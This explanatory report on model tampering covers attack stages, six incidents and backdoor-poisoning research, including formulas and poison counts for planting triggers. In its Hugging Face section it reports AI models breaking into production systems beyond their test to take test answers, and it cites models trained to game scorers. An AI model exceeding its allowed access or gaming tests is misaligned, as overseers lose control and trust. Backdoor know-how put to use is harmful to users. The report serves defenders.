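# Model Tampering in Training and Deployment: Hidden Behaviour, Forced Outputs, Data Theft and the Defence of Infrastructure

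## What does it mean to tamper with a model?

Model tampering is an unauthorised change to a machine-learning model's training, weights, structure, code or running state. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts its weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A large language model, the kind behind text chatbots, typically has billions of them.

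We can write a model as y = f(x; w), where x is the input, y the output and w the weights. The function f stands for the computational graph, which is the list of operations the model applies to an input and the order in which they run. Training produces the weights from data, so w = T(D), where D is the training data and T the training code. An attacker who wants a different y for the same x can change w or f directly, change D or T before the weights exist, or take over the software that passes x to the model and returns y.

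Model tampering has several names. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the US research organisation RAND, calls it model manipulation. The handbook's page on the threat, *Model Manipulation*, covers an attacker who "alters, replaces, or steals a pretrained model" and puts malicious functions into its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term model poisoning. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue for developers and users of AI, has two entries: model source tampering, which affects code, dependencies or weights, and model deployment tampering, which affects the components that put a model into service. *Same same but also different*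 (Chuvakin, 2025), Google Cloud's guidance on AI supply chains, uses "model tampering".

### Why a model differs from ordinary software

A conventional program that controls a water pump might contain a line that stops the pump when pressure passes 8 bar. An engineer can read that line and see if someone has changed the 8 to 80. A model that has learned the same behaviour from records of past operation has no such line. Its behaviour depends on many weights together, so a reviewer cannot look up the effect of changing a single weight from 0.31 to 0.29. The usual way to find out is to run the model and observe what it does.

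Google's *SAIF risk map components* says that data takes over part of the work that code used to do, so attacks on weights can do as much damage as attacks on code. RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) notes that rule-based systems give predictable outputs for fixed rules, whereas learned systems give probabilistic outputs by processes that people find hard to inspect. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and finds that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many can be only partly patched, because they come from the learning process and not from a coding error that a programmer could correct.

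Much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are adopted because they appear to work in practice.

A model is also software. It is stored in a file, depends on libraries and runs on a server, all of which have familiar weaknesses.

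### From training data to output

A water utility might use a model to recommend pump settings to its staff, trained on past demand, pressures and pump speeds. Poisoning means placing harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. According to Google, an attacker can do this while the data are in storage, during training, or before the data enter the organisation, for instance by altering a public source that the developer later collects. Alhajjar and colleagues judge that weaknesses in training data carry the greatest overall risk of the components they examined, because a flaw learned from the data carries over into every later deployment. If the utility started from a general model that another company trained and adapted it with its own records, a step known as fine-tuning, the other company's data matter too.

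The training code comes next. It includes the learning algorithm, the definition of the model's layers and a long chain of third-party libraries. Vassilev and colleagues list control of source code as a separate attacker capability, and their examples include the random number generator. A developer can therefore train on clean data and still get corrupted weights. The definition of the layers determines the computational graph, and Google warns that malicious logic placed there can survive a full retraining.

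When training ends, the developer saves the weights, and often the graph, to a file, and may publish it on a model hub, an online library from which others download models. Anyone with write access to the file's storage can replace the file or edit the weights in it. Hashes and digital signatures can expose changes made after the developer approved the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and a digital signature is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Neither detects tampering through the training data or code, because the weights are already corrupted when the developer unknowingly hashes and signs them.

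Few models run in exactly the form that training produced. The utility's engineers may convert the file to a format that suits their hardware, and may round the weights to fewer digits to save memory. These changes are legitimate, but the new file no longer matches the original's hash, so someone has to approve it. RAND lists tampering with the build, packaging and serialisation processes (serialisation means writing a model to a file) among the ways an attacker can compromise a model.

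Serving software then loads the converted file, receives requests, and returns answers. To save time, it often groups several users' requests into a batch that the model processes in one pass. An attacker who controls this software can alter inputs or answers without changing the model's weights. Google cites TorchServe, a tool for serving PyTorch models, where critical flaws reportedly let outsiders run their own code. Operators can confine such software in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read, change or contact.

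While the model runs, its weights, code and temporary data are in the computer's memory. This runtime state can come to differ from the file the operator approved. *Runtime conventional security threats*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an attacker who alters the parameters inside the live system, and classes this as "direct runtime model poisoning". Two hardware measures are relevant at this stage. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to shield code and data from the rest of the machine, and attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software it has loaded.

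The output, here a recommended pump speed, comes last. It goes to an operator's screen or straight to operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. An attacker on the network between the model and the controller can replace the number in transit.

Published classifications differ in how much of this path they cover. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. Its glossary places poisoning in the training stage, while its main text refers to modifying a trained model, and neither clearly covers a change to a copy in memory. OWASP sorts poisoning by where it happens, with separate entries for data, the development environment, the supply chain and runtime. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity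 and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also includes the run-time environment and the hardware in the attack surface. A utility that built its checklist from the NIST taxonomy alone would have to add the serving and memory stages from other sources. The OWASP wording may spread, because the project has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and 50 to standards for the EU AI Act, according to its *AI Security Overview*.

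### What tampering is not

Three other kinds of attack can produce similar symptoms, and each calls for different defences.

In evasion, the attacker changes the input x but not f or w. The altered input, called an adversarial example, leads the model to a wrong answer. The classic case is a stop sign with stickers that a self-driving car's vision model misreads until someone removes them.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email. This works because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, these models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The attacker needs control over a document but not over the model. Attacks are harder to classify when they target the database of documents that some systems search before they answer, or the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks. False entries there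 can mislead the system for weeks, and OWASP considers the effect very similar to data poisoning, but the model's weights do not change.

Stealing a model copies w and leaves the original unchanged, so this report separates theft from tampering. RAND includes stealing in its description of manipulation, but covers the protection of weights against theft in a separate report. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), excludes theft by network break-in because such theft interferes with neither training nor inference, the running of a model on new inputs. Theft can still help an attacker prepare other attacks. OWASP points out that an attacker with a private copy can experiment with inputs without the access limits and monitoring that protect the original.

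A backdoor is a form of tampering that also depends on a crafted input. It is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data must control both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, and Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need both. A backdoor is still tampering rather than evasion, because the same input would have no special effect on a clean copy of the model.

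### Hidden logic, forced outputs and inference theft

Attackers tamper with models for three main purposes. The first is to plant hidden logic, a backdoor they can use later. The backdoor is valuable because the model behaves normally until it is activated, so the trigger has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise users would set it off by accident and grow suspicious. NIST calls this kind of modification a trojan.

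A forced output is an answer or control signal determined by the attacker rather than the operator. An attacker can produce one through a backdoor or, without needing a trigger, by changing the serving software directly. The NIST scheme classes forced outputs as integrity violations, in which the system works against its intended purpose and towards the attacker's. It has a separate class for availability attacks, which slow a system down or make it useless. Tampering can also do this, but a model that has visibly stopped working is more likely to be investigated than one that is subtly wrong.

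Inference theft means taking the inputs that other people give a model, or the results it produces for them. It is not a standard term, and some writers use the words differently. Willis, in *Inference Theft*, a post for software developers, means outsiders who route their own requests through a company's AI application and leave the company with the bill. The established classifications have only near neighbours:

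- The NIST taxonomy has an entry for leaking information from user interactions, under privacy compromises.
- RAND's *Input Extraction* describes attackers who infer what a user submitted by analysing the model's outputs, which requires no tampering.
- OWASP lists "input data leak", a conventional attack on prompts in storage or in transit.

None of these entries specifically covers a model altered to collect or pass on other people's data. The opportunity exists because inputs have to be unencrypted when an ordinary model processes them, and a shared batch puts several users' data in the same memory.

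### Who can reach which stage

An attacker usually occupies one of four positions. A supplier provides data, a base model, a library, a conversion tool or a hosting service. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a malicious training provider that plants a bypass in a customer's model. An insider has legitimate access to the systems where people develop or run the model. An intruder gets in from outside, and RAND mentions stolen credentials, misconfigurations and weak isolation as the means.

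A less familiar attacker is the fellow user. Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same machines, so one customer may be able to interfere with another's program. Vassilev and colleagues include in their glossary the Rowhammer attack, which exploits electrical disturbance between memory cells and requires only an unprivileged process on the victim's machine. Google gives a software example in which researchers found that models on Hugging Face, a large model hub, shared inference infrastructure in a way that let a malicious model tamper with any other model.

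| Stage | Supplier | Insider | Intruder | Fellow user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Through data it provides or publishes | Development staff | Through development systems | Not usually |
| Training code | Through libraries | Development staff | Through development systems | Not usually |
| Saved file | Before delivery | Anyone with write access | Through storage or a hub account | If storage lacks separation |
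| Conversion | Through the conversion tool | Engineers who prepare the release | Through build systems | On a shared conversion service |
| Serving software | Through libraries or hosting | Operations staff | Through the live system | If isolation fails |
| Memory | Through its code or as host | Administrators | Through the live system | If isolation fails |
| Output | Through serving code or as host | Operations staff | Through the live system or network | If isolation fails |

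RAND rates the difficulty of manipulating a model as moderate and the consequences as high. It adds that the growth of open model repositories and weak means of checking where a model came from have made such attacks easier. These ratings are expert judgements on a coarse scale and do not measure how often attacks occur. They fit the supplier column of the table, where one corrupted library or base model can reach many organisations that have never dealt with the attacker. A utility that runs a downloaded model on its own dedicated machines avoids attacks from fellow users, but it still depends on everyone who created or handled the file before it arrived.

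## How have attackers reached models, and what have they done so far?

A news report about "hacked AI" may establish only one of three things: that attackers got into a system, that they changed a model, or that they caused harm. The table lists these separately for six events between June 2024 and November 2026.

| Event | Who had access | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, June–July 2024 | An intern (alleged) | Code used in training (alleged) | Disrupted training jobs; the size of the loss is in dispute |
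| Ultralytics, December 2024 | An outside attacker | Code in four software releases | Cryptocurrency mining and data theft on users' machines |
| Grok, February 2025 | An employee | The chatbot's instructions | Grok left out sources critical of two public figures |
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone xAI has not named | The chatbot's instructions | Off-topic political answers for some hours |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models during a test | No hosted model, according to Hugging Face | Access to five customer datasets and to internal credentials |
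| Prime Intellect, November 2026 | An unauthorised party | The weights of a model in service | The model stopped refusing harmful requests for 53 hours |

### Access to a model hub

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and they went looking for the answers to the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of the company's data-processing machines to run code. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several groups of internal servers. When Hugging Face published this on 16 July, it did not yet know whose models were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

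Hugging Face caught the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity separately.

On 16 July Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it had "verified clean". In a later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company reported that the only customer content the intruder accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. It was also firmer about models than before, ruling out any effect on other customer-facing ones.

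OpenAI's statement does not address changes to hosted models. It describes models that were "hyperfocused" on finding test solutions and took the solutions from a production database. The finding that nobody altered a hosted model therefore depends on Hugging Face's investigation, which reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs. The July disclosure does not explain how the company checked the model files, for example whether it compared them with hashes recorded before the break-in. Neither company says whether the intruder could have changed a model if it had tried. But the timeline describes the intruder moving into the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code, so an intruder with another aim might have done more with the same access.

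First statements after a breach are provisional, including any reassurances, and both companies also revised theirs. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists later corrections to the campaign's length and the description of the datasets. The Record pointed out that OpenAI had not said what data the models accessed or how long they had access before anyone noticed.

### Malware in the software around a model

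Ultralytics publishes a Python library for YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images. Programmers install the library from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, an attacker put malicious code into four releases. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker produced the first two by interfering with the project's automated build process on GitHub, where the developers keep their code. After the developers published clean versions, the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked to upload two more infected releases. The attacker used no flaw in PyPI itself.

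The added code downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency. The miner started when a user set up a YOLO model, according to *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the attack's entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. One of the later releases also sent the attacker the victim's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys.

Users found the attack within about a day. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports that the code on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub, and that one user complained that processor use had jumped to 100 per cent. Google banned other users from Colab, its service for running code on its computers, for "suspected abusive activity".

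The number of machines the attacker reached is uncertain. The library had 61 million downloads, but that figure covers its whole history. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, recovered 196 of the messages that infected machines sent to the attacker on 7 December. All of them arrived within two minutes, from at most 34 network addresses, and nearly half came from automated jobs on GitHub. The attacker's free collection service kept only the first hundred messages for each operating system, so the attacker may have reached more machines than these figures indicate.

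Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer also investigated whether the attacker had used a malicious model. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models, but the researchers judged these to be false alarms and found that the attacker had edited only Python source code. The incident still counts as tampering under the broad definition, which includes changes to a model's code. But the added code did not change the model's answers, so someone who used an infected copy to find cars in a photograph would have got the usual result, perhaps more slowly.

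The case also shows that a valid record of where software came from does not guarantee that the software is safe. PyPI can store a signed record, called a publish attestation, that links a release to its source code and build process. The early infected releases had genuine attestations because they had passed through the project's real build process, so investigators knew to look for the fault in the source code or the build. The later releases had no attestations, which showed that they had been uploaded from outside that process. A customer who required a valid attestation would have rejected the later releases but installed the early ones.

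### Changes to a chatbot's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI has acknowledged two unauthorised changes to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator sends to the model with each user's message. It is part of x in the formula y = f(x; w), so the weights did not change. The operator controls this part of x, and anyone who edits it can steer the answers to every user at once. RAND's description of model manipulation would cover such a case because it includes changes to configuration. The NIST taxonomy's description of prompt injection fits less well, because nobody hid instructions in a document for the model to read.

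In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone at the company to confirm it (Fortune, 2025). Users found the instruction because they could read the system prompt, and xAI then removed it. If Babuschkin's account is right, this was an unauthorised change without hostile intent.

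The May change was much easier to see. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how the bot began to mention claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users posted examples. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and someone deleted many of them.

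xAI gave its explanation only after reporters had been asking for more than a day. It said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. This is a clear case of a forced output. BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee and reports that it had bypassed the company's normal code review. Platformer notes that xAI left open who was responsible.

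As one remedy, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, IT-Online reports, the public can comment on each change. The February case suggests this can work, since readers of the prompt caught the problem. But it depends on the published prompt matching the one xAI runs, and someone who can bypass code review to change the running prompt might leave the published copy unchanged.

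### A swap of the weights

Prime Intellect, which sells access to openly available models on its own servers, has disclosed the clearest case so far of altered weights in a live service. On 19 November 2026, it reported that an unauthorised party had replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, with a modified copy. The copy answered customers from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 on 10 November (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*).

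Someone had altered this copy's weights to weaken or remove its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. The rest of the deployment was unchanged, including the serving configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes.

Prime Intellect tested the modified weights on two capability benchmarks, including a set of difficult science questions called GPQA Diamond, and the scores did not change. Customers who checked only that the service still solved problems correctly would have had no reason to suspect a swap. But the modified copy refused almost nothing on safety benchmarks, so customers whose products relied on the model to turn down dangerous requests lost that protection for two days.

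Unlike in the Grok case in May, the attacker removed a restriction and did not dictate particular answers. The case confirms that an unauthorised party can replace the weights of a commercial service, which an attacker would also have to do to install a model with a backdoor.

### Interference with training

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, alleges that a former intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt model training. The reported motive was frustration over how the company allocated resources (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*). The intern worked in a commercial technology department and had legitimate access to company systems, which makes this an insider case.

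ByteDance dismissed the intern in August but confirmed the matter publicly only in October, after posts about it had spread on Chinese social media. The posts described a virus in the training system, 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of up to 10 million dollars. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, repeats the dollar figure in the headline but also reports that ByteDance called the claims about money and processors "seriously exaggerated". ByteDance also said the interference had not affected its large models, online business or commercial projects.

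The company then sued for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars), roughly a ninth of the rumoured loss, plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the alleged target as the infrastructure for training large language models. That description and ByteDance's claim that its large models were unaffected could both be true if the intern's changes wasted time and computing power without affecting any model the company released. A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024, which means only that it agreed to hear the claim.

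Neither Xu nor Rogelberg reports how ByteDance discovered the interference. In NIST's terms, the alleged act was an attack on availability because it stopped training from running properly. Nobody has accused the intern of planting a hidden behaviour, but someone who can edit training code to make a job fail may also be able to make it finish with corrupted weights.

### Demonstrations

Researchers have demonstrated several kinds of tampering that no known attacker has used. An attack counts as a demonstration if the system's owner agreed to it, and as an incident if not. Demonstrations are often carried out on a copy built for the purpose. The July 2026 break-in was an incident because Hugging Face had not agreed to it, although for OpenAI it began as a test.

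Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios against the systems in which companies train and store models. These systems include Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML, two widely used cloud services for machine learning, and MLflow, a tool for keeping track of models. X-Force Red, the IBM team Hawkins belongs to, had carried out these scenarios in authorised tests for clients.

Every scenario starts with valid credentials, which the testers obtained by phishing, from a shared company folder or from a public code repository. One set of credentials often led to another. In one scenario, a data scientist's notebook, a document that mixes code and results, contained the password to the model-tracking server in plain text. Two of the seven scenarios end with the testers stealing a model, and two end with them replacing a model file.

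Hawkins calls the replacement "model poisoning", but uses the term differently from the NIST taxonomy. The testers hid a command in the file to take control of the machine that loaded it, and did not change how the model answered. Hawkins mentions that an intruder could afterwards replace a deployed model with a harmful version, but does not report having done so.

The most useful finding for defenders may be that the testers needed only read access to SageMaker itself, because they could write to the separate storage that held the model files. A water utility might strictly control who can register a new pump-scheduling model but leave the stored file open to anyone with access to the company's cloud storage. Hawkins recommends restricting and logging access to the model storage, and checking that the models in it haven't been altered. The article also includes searches that raise an alert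 when one account lists the available models, downloads one and uploads a replacement within 24 hours.

These tests show that the attacks work in real corporate environments once an attacker has credentials, but they do not measure frequency. Hawkins gives neither the number of clients nor the number of failed attempts, and organisations that pay for such tests may differ from those that do not. The hardware attack covered by Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, is also a research result, not an incident.

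### Is tampering common?

Malware that spreads through models and their libraries is a documented problem, as in the Ultralytics attack and in files on model hubs that run an attacker's code when someone opens them. Altered behaviour is much rarer in the public record. Of the six events in the table, only the two changes to Grok and the Prime Intellect swap caused a model in service to answer differently, and only the swap involved the weights. None of the six is a reported case of a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

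Figures for malware cannot be used to estimate how often attackers alter a model's behaviour. A criminal who wants to mine cryptocurrency needs the victim's processor and has no reason to change the model's outputs. Counts of files flagged by scanners can also include false alarms, such as those about Ultralytics models on Hugging Face.

The small number of public cases is hard to interpret because it depends on how many cases occurred, what share of them victims discovered, and what share of those discoveries became public. If there had been 40 cases, victims had discovered one in ten, and half of those discoveries had become public, we would know of two. We would also know of two if only two cases had occurred and both had become public.

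Both shares are probably low for hidden changes. The Ultralytics miner overloaded processors and got users banned, and Grok publicly brought South Africa into unrelated conversations. A model that gives a wrong answer only on a rare input would have no such obvious effects. Several companies also disclosed incidents late or under pressure. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal two months afterwards, when rumours were already circulating, and xAI explained the May change after users had drawn wide attention to it. Prime Intellect disclosed the swap nine days after it ended.

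So the lack of reported backdoors is only weak evidence that deployed models have none. A search that found none is stronger evidence, so Hugging Face's statement about its hosted models carries some weight even though the company has not published its method.

No account of these six events describes an attack on a model that controlled a power, water or transport system. The targets were chatbots, training jobs, an image-recognition library and a model hub. Attacks on infrastructure models may still have happened elsewhere, for the reasons just given, and operators may have security reasons not to disclose them. The Ultralytics attack is probably the closest precedent for these operators, because the attackers did not need to target a particular victim. A utility that used the library to inspect photographs of its pipes could have installed the miner and exposed its access keys through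 a routine software update.

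## How can interference with training leave a hidden behaviour in a model?

None of the six events above involved a backdoor planted through training, so the evidence on such backdoors comes from models that researchers corrupted on purpose. In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train an image classifier and accepts it only if it scores well on images the company has not seen. A dishonest trainer must therefore make the model give normal results on ordinary images, so that the customer accepts it, but give a result the trainer has chosen on images that contain the trigger.

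The researchers first tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a small mark to each copy, gave the copies wrong labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. The network then gave more than 99 per cent of marked digits the intended wrong label. When all marked copies of one digit had the same wrong label, the network's error on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the marked copies.

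They then trained three versions of a network to recognise US traffic signs, each with a different sticker as its trigger. All three misclassified over 90 per cent of stop signs bearing the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 per cent for a network trained without a trigger, so a customer who looked only at averages might have accepted any of them. A breakdown by type of sign would have given the customer reason to suspect one version, which recognised 76.3 per cent of ordinary speed-limit signs, against 88.3 per cent for the network without a trigger.

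### Two losses in one sum

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds a second loss to the first:

L(w) = Σ_C ℓ(f(x; w), y) + λ Σ_P ℓ(f(t(x); w), y*)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. The first sum runs over the clean examples C and is small when the model gives the right output y for each ordinary input x. The second sum runs over the poisoned examples P, where t(x) is an input with the trigger added and y* is the output the attacker wants. This sum is small when the model gives y* for each t(x). The number λ is the weight on the second sum. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes this as training one model for two conflicting tasks at once.

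An attacker who can only add data does not need to write this formula into any code. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same objective as one ordinary loss over the clean and poisoned examples together. Here λ equals 1, and the number of poisoned examples determines their weight in the loss.

A small share of poisoned examples can account for most of the total training loss. Suppose a classifier handles 10,000 clean examples well, with an average loss of 0.01, and gets 100 poisoned examples badly wrong, with an average loss of 5. The clean examples contribute 100 to the total and the poisoned ones 500, although the poisoned ones make up only about 1 per cent of the data. The training algorithm can reduce the total most by learning the backdoor. This need not disturb the main task, because no clean example contains the trigger. A test on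 ordinary inputs measures only performance without the trigger, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

### Data, training code and fine-tuning

Developers of large language models begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. An outsider can try to poison this collection by publishing text, but has no control over which documents the developer keeps or over any later stage of training.

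An attacker who can edit the training code can plant a hidden behaviour without touching the data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered the code that computes the loss so that it created poisoned examples during training and added their loss to the ordinary one. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the data, the running code or the finished model.

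Software tests may not reveal a change to the training code. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) notes that machine-learning projects often have no tests of whether this code is correct, and that training on the main task still looks normal. A company that trains on its own premises with its own private data is exposed if it imports the altered code. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* says this route has the most potential victims, because the attacker changes code that many projects share. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also used this attack to give a model a covert task that violated people's privacy.

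Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and developers usually keep them private. An attacker therefore needs a role in writing, storing or supplying the examples, for instance as a contractor, but may then need to poison only a small number of them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500, or 0.4 per cent of the whole set, made the attack succeed on over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, the success rate stayed near zero.

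| Where the attacker interferes | What the attacker needs | What a review of the developer's data could find |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A way to publish text that the developer collects | Poisoned documents among a vast number of clean ones |
| Training code | A way to change the code or a library it uses | Nothing, because the code makes the poisoned examples as it runs |
| Fine-tuning data | A role in writing, storing or supplying examples | Poisoned examples in a set that people may be able to read |
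| A base model that the developer fine-tunes | Control over the model before delivery | Nothing, because the backdoor is already in the weights |

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, large models are safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to supply more poisoned text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported a test of this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

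The researchers planted a harmless behaviour: the model should produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured it using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise at the end of training exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

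The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Developers who follow a common rule of thumb train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For N poisoned documents of average length d and a model with P parameters, the poisoned share is then

share = N × d / (20 × P)

Under this rule, the 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion. The attack worked about equally well in both. If it had required 0.1 per cent of the data, an attacker would have needed roughly 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. If 250 documents were still enough for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, their share would be about 0.000003 per cent, but Souly and colleagues did not test anything near that size.

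Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them probably does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that switches the answer from English to German. The backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

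A filter that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents would therefore stop an attacker who had placed 250 of them, but perhaps not one who had placed 25,000. An attacker may or may not be able to place that many. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

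### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, more clean data made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) found that it can also make a backdoor stronger. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers that contained no German words. Every request in this poisoned set included the same user name, which served as the trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered in German.

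They next mixed the same 5,000 examples with 100,000 number lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The resulting model gave German answers to 72 per cent of ordinary questions that included the trigger name and to none that did not. Longer training could not explain the change, because training for the same number of steps on the poisoned examples alone produced no German. Even 20 times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

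A second experiment used a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the test that scored its work, under a system prompt that told it to. Developers sometimes add such prompts during training so that the model learns to misbehave only on request. Trained on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned (broadly harmful or hostile) answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions under that prompt. When clean examples replaced 80 per cent of them, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under the same prompt but was only 4.5 per cent under a normal one, close to the untrained model's 4.3 per cent. The figures under the special prompt are the highest that each set-up reached during training.

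Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned set, the number task and the trigger always occur together, so the training algorithm cannot tell which of them goes with German. It tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent feature. An ordinary question contains no number task, so the model answers it in English. The clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1 is

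B = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the hidden behaviour to the task and the trigger respectively, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. As an illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, B is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises it to 0.76. These values are close to the measured 0 and 72 per cent, but the researchers could choose the constants freely, so the match is only weak support for the formula. The formula also fails to explain why Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

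The result is consistent with the study of 250 documents, where each poisoned document showed the gibberish right after the trigger and so left no such ambiguity. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models and a digit classifier, using poisoned data they had built themselves. They tested neither pretraining nor full fine-tuning of larger models. A developer who tests a supplier's batch of data by fine-tuning a trial model on it alone might find nothing wrong, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor once mixed with the rest of the training set.

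### Does later training remove a backdoor?

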